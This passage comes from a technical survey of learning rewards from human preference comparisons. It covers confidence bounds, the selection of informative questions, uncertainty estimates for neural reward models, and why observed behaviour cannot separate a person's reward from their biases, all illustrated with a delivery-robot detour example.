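Leaving λ aside, the proof combines a lower bound on curvature with an upper bound on noise. The estimate θ̂ minimises the loss −ℓ/n, whose curvature is at least γΣ everywhere. At a distance Δ from the true θ, the loss is therefore at least (γ/2)‖Δ‖² above its tangent line at the true θ. The loss at θ̂ is no higher than at the true θ, so the slope at the true θ must lower the loss by at least (γ/2)‖Δ‖² between the two points. A slope of size s can lower it by at most s‖Δ‖, so ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2s/γ. The slope is an average of n independent errors yᵢ − pᵢ, each with mean zero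 and size at most 1. A standard inequality for such averages bounds s by a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The dimension d appears because noise can shift the estimate in d independent directions. When the features come from a language model, d matters far more than the failure probability δ. It is in the thousands, whereas log(1/δ) is about 3 for a failure probability of 5 per cent and about 14 for one in a million. The number of comparisons n appears under a square root, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. When annotators rank K answers at once, the learner can split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, but n in the bound for rankings is still the number of rankings.

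The constant γ loosens the bound most because it shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows. Suppose that θ and the detours may lie anywhere between 0 and 10 minutes. The log-odds can then reach 10, and γ is about 1/22,000. Even with C equal to 1, the same argument would require almost 8 billion answers to guarantee precision to half a minute, while the large-sample formula requires 62. The gap arises partly because the bound treats every answer as the least informative one possible. The proof also combines the smallest curvature with the largest noise, which squares γ, even though the curvature is smallest at extreme odds, where the noise is also smallest.

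Later work makes the bound less pessimistic by using self-concordance, a property of the logistic curve. A lemma that *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) takes from earlier work shows that the curvatures at two points differ by a factor of at most e^(distance between them). Once the robot's estimate is known to be within a minute of the true θ, the curvatures at the two differ by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, and the worst case over the whole 10 minutes no longer matters. The algorithm in *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) begins with an exploration phase that narrows the confidence set for this purpose. However, the length of that phase is proportional to the worst-case constant and also contains a factor of 336², or about 113,000.

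The size measure ‖v‖ limits the error only in directions that the questions tested, and λ adds just a weak limit elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four options in which all but one of the comparisons concern the same pair. The remaining comparison is the only evidence about the most important weight, and its answer is misleading more than a quarter of the time. A learner that acts on θ̂ then loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however large n is. The confidence set remains long in the direction tested only once, so a learner that ranks options by their lowest plausible reward avoids the mistake.

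### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The ellipsoid and the bound of Zhu and colleagues both assume the questions were fixed before the first answer. A learner that chooses its experiments usually breaks this assumption. Suppose the robot asks about a 5-minute detour, and then about 7 minutes if the owner accepts or 3 minutes if the owner declines. If the questions were 5 and 7, the first answer must have been yes. Given the list of questions, the first error yᵢ − pᵢ therefore no longer averages zero, so the step that bounds the noise fails.

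The resulting bias can be large. Suppose an owner accepts a 5-minute detour exactly half the time, and the robot moves on to another street after a yes but asks once more after a no. Half the time the robot records one acceptance out of one, a quarter of the time one out of two, and a quarter of the time none out of two. The recorded acceptance rate is 62.5 per cent on average, even though every answer was honest and heard correctly. Choosing each question using only the features of earlier questions would not cause this bias, but the most informative detour depends on θ, and the robot learns about θ from the answers.

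Checking the interval repeatedly causes another error. A 95 per cent interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing θ when the time of the check is fixed in advance. If the robot computes an interval at ten evenly spaced points during questioning, the chance that at least one misses θ is about 19 per cent, and with unlimited checks it approaches certainty. A robot that stops as soon as an interval supports some conclusion may well stop at one that misses θ.

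Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, repair both faults with an argument about fair games. For any wrong candidate θ′, consider the ratio

M = (probability of all answers so far under θ′) / (their probability under the true θ).

M starts at 1, and each new answer y multiplies it by p(y; θ′)/p(y; θ). The average of this factor, over answers drawn from the true model, is

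sum over y of p(y; θ) × p(y; θ′)/p(y; θ) = sum over y of p(y; θ′) = 1.

The calculation holds for any question, including one that the learner picked after studying every earlier answer. M is therefore a martingale: its expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair casino. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Because this bound covers all steps together, it is safe to look at the data at any time.

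The true θ is unknown, but the learner can average the likelihood over all candidates with weights fixed in advance, for example equal weights on values from 0 to 10. The average of M is also a martingale. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the likelihood of the true θ always stays above δ times the average likelihood. At any moment, the values of θ whose likelihood is above this threshold form a valid confidence set.

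With many features the average is hard to compute, so Lee and colleagues replace it with an explicit limit. Their set contains every θ whose log-likelihood lies within

log(1/δ) + d log(2eSG/d)

of the peak, where S bounds the length of θ and G is the steepest slope of the log-likelihood (the second logarithm counts as 1 if it is smaller than that). G grows at most in proportion to the number of answers, so the allowance grows only with its logarithm. Earlier sets designed for yes-or-no answers multiplied log(1/δ) by S, and general-purpose sets grew as e^S.

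Lee and colleagues also derive an ellipsoid, which is easier to compute with but has a squared radius larger by a factor of 2(1 + S). Bounds of this form are called self-normalised because they measure the error relative to the information in the questions actually asked, and that information is random when the questions are chosen adaptively.

The robot needs more answers if it is to be free to choose each question by any rule and stop at any time. With detours at the point of indifference, the explicit limit gives a margin of half a minute either way after about 400 answers. With a single unknown, the robot can compute the average likelihood numerically, which reduces the number to a little over 200. That is still more than three times the 62 needed for the ordinary interval.

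### When the true reward lies outside the class

All these bounds assume that some θ in the learner's class describes the person correctly. Zhu and colleagues show that if none does, the estimate converges, with unlimited data, to the candidate whose predicted choice frequencies are closest to the real ones, averaged over the questions asked. This is because a candidate's average loss is the randomness of the answers, which is the same for every candidate, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the candidate's predicted frequencies are from the real ones. If the true reward is in the class, its divergence is zero and the estimate converges to it.

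Suppose the owner would accept 4 minutes of delay to avoid a close pass by an adult and 8 minutes to avoid one by a small child, but the robot assumes a single acceptable delay, θ, for all pedestrians. It asks only about 5-minute detours, and 80 per cent of its questions concern adults. The owner accepts 27 per cent of the detours around adults and 95 per cent of those around children, or 41 per cent overall. A single θ of 4.6 minutes predicts that overall rate. The 95 per cent interval typically runs from 4.1 to 5.1 after 62 answers and from 4.58 to 4.66 after 10,000, so neither interval contains 4 or 8. If half of the questions had concerned children, the interval would have narrowed around 5.5 instead.

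An anytime-valid confidence set would fail in the same way, because its fair game depends on the true reward being among the candidates.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, when linear rewards are learned from demonstrations, the squared error of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/n, even when no reward in the class would produce the expert's behaviour. But that error is relative to the best-fitting reward in the class, whose distance from the true reward has no bound.

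A richer class reduces the bias but requires more questions. With separate reward parameters for adults and children, the robot needs about 62 well-placed questions about children, or 310 in total if only one in five concerns a child. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to non-linear rewards, such as a reward model whose whole neural network is trained. The extended bound includes a term that depends on how strongly the reward curves as its parameters change, and this term does not shrink as n grows. They leave open whether a better bound exists.

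### Intervals when annotators differ

Data for language models come from many people, and treating them all as equally consistent is another simplification that can be wrong. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all annotators share one linear reward but differ in how reliably they choose the better answer. They model each annotator's consistency β as a weighted sum of characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. β can be negative for an annotator who tends to choose the worse answer.

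The learner now has to estimate the reward and the consistency weights together, but the data depend only on their product, so Liu, Lu and Sun fix the scale by setting the weight on one characteristic to 1. Their algorithm then alternates, improving one set of weights while holding the other fixed. The convergence proof requires a starting point close enough to the true weights.

Estimating consistency uses up some of the information about the reward. If H is divided into blocks for the reward weights (r), the consistency weights (c) and their interaction, the information left for the reward is

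H_rr − H_rc H_cc⁻¹ H_cr.

In the earlier case of a robot that asks only about a 3-minute detour, the subtraction leaves exactly zero, so the interval for θ is infinitely wide, but the subtraction leaves more than zero when the questions vary.

Liu, Lu and Sun first checked their intervals on simulated annotators, with three reward weights and two consistency weights. Across 2,000 trials, the nominal 95 per cent intervals for the weights contained the true values 95 to 96 per cent of the time. For the rewards of particular answers, coverage was sometimes only 92 per cent with 200 or 400 comparisons but reached 95 per cent with 600. The intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so some shortfall is expected in small samples.

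They then took 42,306 comparisons of language-model answers from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The features were 2,048 numbers from a small pre-trained model. Annotators aged 55 to 64 were more consistent than the baseline group (coefficient 0.283, interval 0.277 to 0.289). People who were somewhat familiar with language models were also more consistent, while people unsure whether they had used one directly were less consistent.

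Those intervals may be too narrow. The theory assumes independent comparisons, but each annotator supplied about 28 on average, and several could come from the same prompt. The model also treats anyone who disagrees with the shared reward as less rational, so an older annotator who appears consistent may just have tastes closer to those of the majority. If annotators want different things, a single shared reward is misspecified, and the intervals do not account for that error.

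Intervals can change the result when the learned reward is used to compare models. Liu, Lu and Sun compared zephyr-7b-beta and dolly-v2-7b on 805 prompts, with one answer from each model per prompt, and counted a win only if the interval for the difference in reward excluded zero. For a film review, the rewards were 0.494 and 0.472, but the interval ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so the result was a tie. For a cocktail recipe, the interval ran from 0.384 to 2.708, so zephyr won. With ties counted as half, zephyr's win rate was 50.4 per cent, or only six more wins than losses.

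The number of ties may be too high. The calculation treats the errors in the two rewards as independent because the answers came from different models, but both rewards use the same estimate θ̂. If two answers have similar features, most of the error cancels in the difference, and the correct interval is narrower. Any such interval expresses confidence only about which answer the fitted reward scores higher, and the reward may still be wrong. In the cocktail example, the user asked for a Bloody Mary, and the winning answer gave a recipe with tequila instead of vodka.

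In their last experiment, Liu, Lu and Sun had a language model write up to 128 answers to each prompt. The learner then picked the answer with either the highest estimated reward or the highest lower confidence limit on the reward. They tested four versions of the selection rule, each with five different numbers of answers. Using the lower confidence limit scored better in 17 of the 20 comparisons, though with the plain version of the rule it gained only 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. A separate reward model scored the answers, with no new human judgements.

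## Choosing the next question

To estimate θ with half-minute precision, the robot needs 62 answers if every detour is at the point of indifference, but about 340 if every detour is 3 minutes away from θ. Since it doesn't know θ, it has to choose each question using what it has learned so far. A selection rule scores every available question, and the robot asks the one with the best score.

### Volume removal and information gain

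Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, score a question by how much of the set of candidate rewards its answer will remove. After an answer y, each candidate θ keeps a share P(y | θ) of its weight and loses the rest. As in Amin and Singh's greedy rule for mazes, the learner picks the question with the largest guaranteed removal, which means maximising

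min over answers y of E[1 − P(y | θ)],

where E is the average over the current posterior. Suppose the robot starts with every θ from 0 to 10 equally likely. A question about a 5-minute detour removes half the weight either way. The owner would probably accept a 2-minute detour (the chance is 79 per cent), and that answer would remove only 21 per cent. With noiseless answers the rule turns into binary search.

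With noisy answers it has a flaw. Suppose the robot asks the owner to choose between two identical 3-minute detours on empty streets. Every candidate θ gives each answer a probability of one half, so every candidate loses half its weight and the posterior stays as it was. The score is nevertheless 0.5, the highest possible. Biyik, Palan and colleagues (2020), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed expected information gain instead. It goes back to Lindley's work on the design of experiments in 1956, and its formula is

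information gain = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)].

H(y) is the entropy of the answer, which measures in bits how unpredictable it is. A fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain answer has 0. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew θ, because the person's answers are noisy. The difference equals the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior, so the rule picks the question expected to leave the learner least uncertain about θ.

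The gain is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54 bits for the 5-minute detour, 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35 bits for the 2-minute detour, and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the two identical detours. The gain shrinks as the robot learns. Once the robot has estimated θ to within half a minute, even the best question yields only about 0.01 bits.

### D-optimal and G-optimal design

Statisticians who design experiments usually work with the confidence ellipsoid instead of a posterior. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix H, which minimises the volume of the ellipsoid. A learner can do this one question at a time, because a new question with feature difference z multiplies the determinant by

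1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀH⁻¹z.

The factor zᵀH⁻¹z is the variance of the estimated reward difference between the two options. The learner therefore favors questions where this estimate is uncertain and the person finds the two options close in value.

A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of zᵀH⁻¹z over all questions, so that no reward difference remains badly estimated. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the D and G criteria lead to the same division of effort when all answers are equally noisy. Many learners approximate the G criterion by asking the question with the widest interval. This shortcut leaves out p(1 − p), which can greatly increase the number of answers needed. When the robot has a single unknown, its interval for θ − x is equally wide for every detour x, so the shortcut doesn't favour the question that needs 62 answers over the one that needs 340.

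### Questions that matter to the policy

All these rules treat uncertainty about one part of the reward as being as important as uncertainty about another. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, measure information about the choice of policy instead. Their learner finds two policies, π₁ and π₂, that could each be the best and whose difference in return is most uncertain. It then asks the question that maximises

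I(J(π₁) − J(π₂); y),

the information that the answer y carries about that difference.

The robot example shows how this can change which question is chosen. Suppose the robot's penalty for passing adults is between 2 and 10 minutes and its penalty for passing children is between 7 and 9, with all values in each range equally likely. On its round, every detour around adults takes 1 minute and every detour around children takes 8. Maximising information gain about the reward would select a 6-minute question about adults, which yields 0.45 bits, over an 8-minute question about children, which yields 0.06. But the robot will take the 1-minute detours whatever the adult penalty is. Only the children's penalty can change what it does, so the rule based on policies chooses the question about children.

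The drawback is that the robot's estimate for adults still spans a range of 8 minutes, so if roadworks lengthen a detour from 1 minute to 5, the estimate may not be precise enough to determine whether the robot should take it.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, reach a similar rule for comparisons of language-model answers. They want the learner to predict correctly which option of every pair in a fixed pool is better, and it can do so as soon as the interval for the difference excludes zero. Their learner asks about the pair with the largest

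(half-width of the interval) − |estimated difference|,

which is how far the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. On the robot's round, the adult detours are worth 5 ± 4 more than the direct route and the child detours 0 ± 1. The scores are −1 and 1, so the robot asks about children. The widest-interval shortcut would ask about adults.

Zhao and Jun prove that the widest-interval shortcut can need far more answers than their rule. When all but one of d unrelated questions have a reward difference of 1 and the last has a small difference ε, the shortcut asks every question almost equally often, though only the last needs so many answers. It uses on the order of d/ε² answers in total. Their rule drops each question once its interval excludes zero and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 questions and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 answers against 200, before constants and logarithms.

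### How many answers a rule can guarantee

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) bounds the number of questions when a person labels single actions as good or bad. The learner first explores the environment without any reward, then asks about some of the state–action pairs it visited. Let f(z) be the probability that the person calls pair z good. The proof assumes that the learner's class of candidate functions contains the true f, and that the true f differs from one half by more than a margin Δ everywhere.

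The score of a pair is the largest disagreement about it between any two candidates that nearly agree on all the questions chosen so far. This generalises the widest-interval shortcut to non-linear models. Kong and Yang show that the scores of the first N questions add up to at most about D√N, where D measures the complexity of the class and is proportional to the number of features in a linear or logistic model. Scores never rise as questions accumulate, so the last one is at most about D/√N. After about D²/Δ² questions every score is below Δ, and the learner can then tell on which side of one half each f(z) lies. For a task of T steps the total is on the order of

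T · D²/Δ²,

up to logarithms. The scores do not depend on the answers, so the person can receive all the questions in one batch and the complications of adaptive questioning do not arise.

The bound doesn't grow as the required accuracy of the policy rises, although the amount of exploration does. The bound can stay fixed only because each reward is either good or bad, so no error in the reward remains once every label is right. The robot's θ is continuous and would never be exactly right. The bound also depends heavily on the margin, Δ. If labels are right at least 80 per cent of the time, Δ is 0.3. If they are right only 55 per cent of the time, Δ is 0.05 and the bound is 36 times as large. In a small simulation with artificial labels, the learner needed about 70 questions to come within 0.02 of the best policy, while a learner that did not choose its questions needed about 200.

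Zhao and Jun replace the fixed margin with a measure of how hard the particular set of comparisons is. To see where it comes from, suppose the learner spreads n answers over the pool with proportions λ. The variance of the estimated difference for pair z is then zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z/n, with H(λ) the average information per answer. For the interval to exclude zero, the variance must be well below (θ·z)². The number of answers needed is therefore proportional to the largest ratio of the two, and the best proportions give

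ρ* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (θ·z)².

If the pool held only one pair, ρ* would be about 5 for a difference of 1 and about 400 for a difference of 0.1.

The learner cannot compute the best proportions without θ, so it works in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal warm-up. In each round, it uses its latest estimate in place of θ, removes the pairs it has settled, and halves its target error. At the end it asks every question from these rounds again, because the interval that Zhao and Jun use holds only for questions fixed before their answers are collected.

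With high probability the learner orders every pair correctly, and the leading term in the number of answers is ρ* times logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that is reliable on all problems of this kind. They compare the two bounds through the largest log-odds B in the pool. Apart from logarithms and constants, the leading term exceeds the lower bound by a factor of at most

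1 / (8κ), where κ = μ(B)(1 − μ(B)).

That factor is about 1.2 when the log-odds stay within 2, about 19 when they reach 5 and about 2,750 when they reach 10. The method is therefore near-optimal for pools of fairly close comparisons, but the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for pools that contain very lopsided ones.

The comparison also leaves out the other terms of the upper bound, which can be far larger. In one of Zhao and Jun's tests, with 100 simulated pairs and 15 features, the warm-up formula would require about 6 million answers at a failure probability of 5 per cent, while the practical version they ran used 75.

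The goal of ordering every pair correctly makes a learner ask most of its questions about near-ties, where a mistake loses the least reward. If the children justify a detour of up to 8.1 minutes, a robot that wrongly refuses an 8-minute detour loses only 0.1 units of reward. Zhao and Jun defend this goal by arguing that a reward model should rank all answers, including those below the best. But the goal is stricter than necessary for a robot that only has to choose a route.

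### Uncertainty estimates for neural reward models

Every rule so far requires either a posterior or the matrix H, and neither is practical to compute for a large neural network. For a model with 9 billion parameters, H would have about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries. The most common substitute is an ensemble, in which the learner trains several networks from different random starting points and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Other approximations switch off random parts of one network (dropout), fit a normal distribution using the curvature around the trained weights (the Laplace method), or compute a posterior for the last layer only.

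In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attach an ensemble of 100 small networks to the top of a single language model, adding less than 5 per cent to its parameters. Each member is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random one. The random networks keep the members' predictions different where there are no data to make them agree. For each prompt, the language model generates 16 answers, and the learner queries the pair whose predicted choice probabilities have the highest variance across the ensemble.

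One of their prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Two equivalent answers get a score near zero because all the members predict that either is about equally likely to be preferred, so the rule avoids the flaw in volume removal.

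Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a posterior but restrict it to a few directions. They first train the network on eight answered comparisons and record how its weights change along the way. From this record they extract the 200 directions in which the weights varied most, and from then on the network may move only in those directions. The position along them has a normal distribution with mean m and covariance S. An extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates it after each answer y:

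m ← m + K(y − p), with K = Sg / (gᵀSg + V).

Here p is the predicted probability of the answer, g is its gradient along the 200 directions and V is the assumed noise. A surprising answer moves the mean further, and S shrinks in the directions that the question tested. The filter uses each answer once, whereas the other methods reprocess all past answers after each new one. The learner can then draw any number of reward models from the distribution and use them to estimate the information gain.

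Neither paper derives a confidence set for its neural reward model. This matters less for choosing questions than for bounding the error. If the bound comes from an anytime-valid confidence set, such as that of Lee and colleagues, a poor estimate of uncertainty wastes questions but the bound still holds. If the ensemble's spread is used as the bound, the true reward is not guaranteed to lie within it. Zhou and Biyik checked how well predicted probabilities matched the frequency of simulated answers on one task. Their method had the lowest calibration error of the five they compared, but a model can be well calibrated on familiar comparisons and still be wrong about unfamiliar ones.

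### Measured savings

Asghari and colleagues report the largest reduction in the number of comparisons needed. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts and measured how often its answers beat those of the original model. Their method matched a standard procedure that used 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. In place of human raters, they used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, both to choose between answers during training and to calculate the final win rates.

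Choosing better questions accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The standard procedure compares only answers from the original language model, while the new method updates the model after every 64 comparisons and compares its latest answers. The fairest test of question choice compares the new method with another version in the same paper that also updates continually but picks two of the 16 answers at random. The chosen pairs gave better results than the random ones, but the text gives no separate figure for that gain.

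The paper also predicts that a million comparisons with the new method would match a billion with the standard method. This prediction comes from fitting a curve to the win rates and extending it. It is best read as a guess, because the curve for the standard method extends to 5,000 times the largest number of comparisons collected in the experiment.

Zhou and Biyik tested their filter on 12 benchmark tasks that include simulated walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. A simulated annotator compared short clips of behaviour and gave the wrong answer 5 to 15 per cent of the time. Each method started with eight answers and could ask 60 more questions from a pool of 150,000. The researchers ran every method twice, once with questions chosen by information gain and once with random questions, and scored how quickly each method learned to predict the annotator's answers. The table gives the improvement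 over random questions.

| Uncertainty estimate | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last layer only | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Subspace filter | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The subspace filter did not do significantly better with chosen questions than with random ones. It still beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both chose their questions, which implies that it would have beaten the ensemble even with random questions. In this experiment, the way of representing uncertainty mattered more than the choice of questions. A run of the filter took 12 minutes, against 355 for the Laplace method and 780 for the last-layer method. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted the answers well. They attribute this to differences in taste among the workers,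 which a posterior with a single peak cannot represent.

Zhao and Jun's main test used human comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset on helpful and harmless replies. They hid the labels and used each rule to choose which 50 to reveal at a time. Over 50 runs, the rewards learned with their rule predicted the remaining choices more accurately than those learned with five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling, which selects the pair whose estimated difference is closest to zero, started slowly and nearly caught up. They also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight new answers to each prompt. Two other reward models, used as judges, scored the picks made with their rule higher, though some intervals for the improvement included zero.

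The test used labels collected before the experiment began, with one fixed label per pair, instead of asking people questions as it ran. It therefore could not show whether people would answer differently when most of the pairs they see are close calls.

### When the informative questions are the hard ones

A natural objection to all these rules is that they choose the questions people answer least reliably. When a person is indifferent between the options, their answer is random, so a learner that seeks out such questions will collect a lot of noise.

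A rule for choosing questions can take the noise in a person's answers into account. Information gain subtracts it, and the factor p(1 − p) in H already allows for it. A near-tie is informative despite its noise because a small change in θ shifts the probability of each answer most there. Biyik, Palan and colleagues report a user study in which questions chosen by information gain were easier for people to answer and led to faster learning. Simulations by Zhou and Biyik partly support this. Of the three rules they tried, the one that scored only how unpredictable the answer was, without subtracting the person's noise, did worst.

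Some kinds of unreliability strengthen the case for close questions. Suppose the owner is inattentive 20 per cent of the time and then answers at random, and the robot knows this. Half-minute precision then takes 96 answers instead of 62 with detours at the point of indifference, and about 1,400 instead of 340 with detours 3 minutes away from it. The increase is larger at 3 minutes because genuine refusals are so rare there that they are hard to detect among the random ones.

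The reply fails if the noise model is wrong. Suppose the owner can't feel a difference of less than a minute and answers at random whenever the detour is within a minute of θ. The best questions are then about detours just over a minute from θ, where about 78 answers would be enough. A robot that assumes the Bradley–Terry model moves its estimate towards θ until the two are less than a minute apart, and from then on the answers it gets are random. The model predicts random answers at the point of indifference, so the robot leaves its estimate there. After 62 answers it reports a margin of half a minute, although its error may be close to a full minute.

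Approximations in neural reward models can introduce the same kind of mistake. Zhou and Biyik's filter gives every answer a noise variance of 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer to a near-tie has a variance of 0.25, so the filter gives these answers too much weight.

Questions away from the point of indifference could expose the robot's mistake, because the owner would accept those detours at a different rate than the robot predicts. An efficient rule avoids such questions because they add little information about θ if the noise model is right. To check its noise model, a learner therefore has to ask some questions that its own rule would reject.

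## What human bias does to the bound

Extra questions can expose a wrong noise model, but some biases leave no trace in any answer. Suppose the owner's true θ is 3, but each minute of delay feels to the owner like 1.5 minutes. The owner weighs the felt delay against the close pass, so

P(person picks the detour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(3 − 1.5x))).

The owner accepts a 2-minute detour half the time, so a robot that assumes β = 1 and keeps asking about its best guess settles on 2. Its 95 per cent interval typically runs from 1.5 to 2.5 after 62 answers and from 1.96 to 2.04 after 10,000. Questions about other detours would suggest that β is 1.5, because 3 − 1.5x equals 1.5(2 − x). But, as with the people who overstated their patience by 2 minutes, an unbiased person (here with θ = 2 and β = 1.5) would give the same answers.

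### Behaviour alone cannot separate a reward from a bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward, at least one planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward.

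Even the negative of the true reward remains possible. A planner that maximises R and a planner that minimises −R choose the same policy, because the policy with the lowest −R is the one with the highest R. An owner who takes a 4-minute detour may dislike delay and close passes and choose well, or may enjoy both and always choose the worse option. The owner would give the same answers in either case.

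A learner that can rule out neither R nor −R cannot guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. For any policy π, the regret is max J − J(π) under R and J(π) − min J under −R, where J is the return under R. These add up to max J − min J, so at least one of them is at least half of that gap. Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues (2017) the general result that for every policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

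Observing the person in more environments does not remove the ambiguity if the person might not act optimally. Amin and Singh could remove it by changing the environment because they assumed that the person always acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann instead suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further experiments would add no information. Even if the robot took its owner to a new street, an owner who maximises R would behave the same way there as one who minimises −R.

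When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Any planner and reward that explain a policy also provide a program for it (apply p to R), so they cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum, because a few extra lines turn the policy into any of them:

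- the person wants nothing and follows π regardless;
- the person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what π does;
- the person hates doing what π does and always does what they hate most.

A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. They ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the buyers' planner would have to include that difference.

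Their claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture with informal support. It also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct explanation is a single character. The problem of −R does not depend on the conjecture. Two minus signs turn the correct explanation into its opposite, so the two are about equally complex. A strict preference for shorter programs might still break the tie, but there is no reason to expect it to favor the correct explanation, since a search for the smallest value takes no more code than a search for the largest.

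### What modest assumptions settle

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that reward learning is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. The impossibility result applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a minimal set of them would let the data determine the rest.

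Even a weak assumption helps the robot a good deal. Suppose its designers assume that the owner usually picks the better option whenever the two differ by more than 1 minute. This rules out an owner who enjoys close passes and an owner who wants nothing, but the robot still can't tell whether θ is 2 or 3. The biased owner usually chooses wrongly only for detours between 2 and 3 minutes, where the wrong option is worse by at most 1 minute, so both explanations satisfy the assumption.

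To decide between them, the designers need to know why a minute feels like a minute and a half. The true θ is 3 if the owner is mistaken about how long the delay lasts, and 2 if the owner makes no mistake and simply finds waiting that unpleasant. The designers cannot tell which is true from the owner's choices between routes. Asking the owner may not settle it either, because people's judgements of what is rational are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these judgements vary between cultures and between people in the same culture. They also describe a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, in which some participants changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle after hearing an argument.

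Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and stays in the game against Bob. She may want his money and believe from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confident play that his hand is better. The two motives are exact opposites but lead to the same move. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if they knew which parts of the procedure represented each.

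A numerical limit on the bias is a stronger assumption, and it lets the robot correct its interval. Suppose the designers know that a minute of delay feels like between 1 and 1.5 minutes. Then θ lies between 1 and 1.5 times the detour at which the owner is indifferent. After 62 answers the range for θ runs from 1.5 to 3.75, and after 10,000 it runs from 1.96 to 3.06. Both ranges contain the true value of 3, but more answers can't make the range narrower than 1 minute.

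### From an error in the human model to an error in the reward

Most human biases are more complicated than a constant factor. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse argues that every human model will be at least slightly wrong, and that the future of inverse reinforcement learning depends on how much error this causes in the learned reward. If the reward error is roughly proportional to the error in the human model, more accurate models of human psychology will produce more accurate rewards. If small modelling errors can cause large reward errors, he thinks researchers should probably give up on the approach.

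Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that either can happen, depending on the shape of the human model. Write h(a | s; θ) for the probability that a person with reward θ takes action a in state s, and m(a | s; θ) for the probability the learner's model assigns to it. They measure the gap between h and m by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

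Their negative result concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering the robot by hand at any distance from a pedestrian. Take any recorded set of actions and any limit on the divergence, however small. There is then a possible person whose behaviour stays within that limit in every state and for every reward, and for whom every recorded action was the likeliest choice, yet whose true reward is far from the learned one. The distance is at least half the width of the whole range of candidates, or 5 minutes if θ lies between 0 and 10. (The theorem as printed implies about 7 minutes, but no value in that range is more than 5 away from an estimate of 5.)

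The proof constructs a person who, if their reward has one particular value, unusually favors the exact actions on record but not nearby ones. The recorded actions occupy such tiny intervals that this bias hardly affects the divergence, but it completely changes which reward best explains the record. In one example, actions range from 0 to 1. A person with θ near 1 prefers high actions, while a person with θ near 0 prefers low ones but gives a billion times the usual weight to a tiny interval around 1. The learner sees a single action at 1 and infers that θ is about 1.

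Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the quirk has to match the recorded actions exactly, and even slightly different actions have to stay improbable.

### When a small modelling error is safe

The positive result excludes such quirks by assuming strong log-concavity: as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least c. Let D be the divergence of m from h at the true θ, averaged over the states that the person visits. Then

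average of |θ̂ − θ|² ≤ (2/c) · D.

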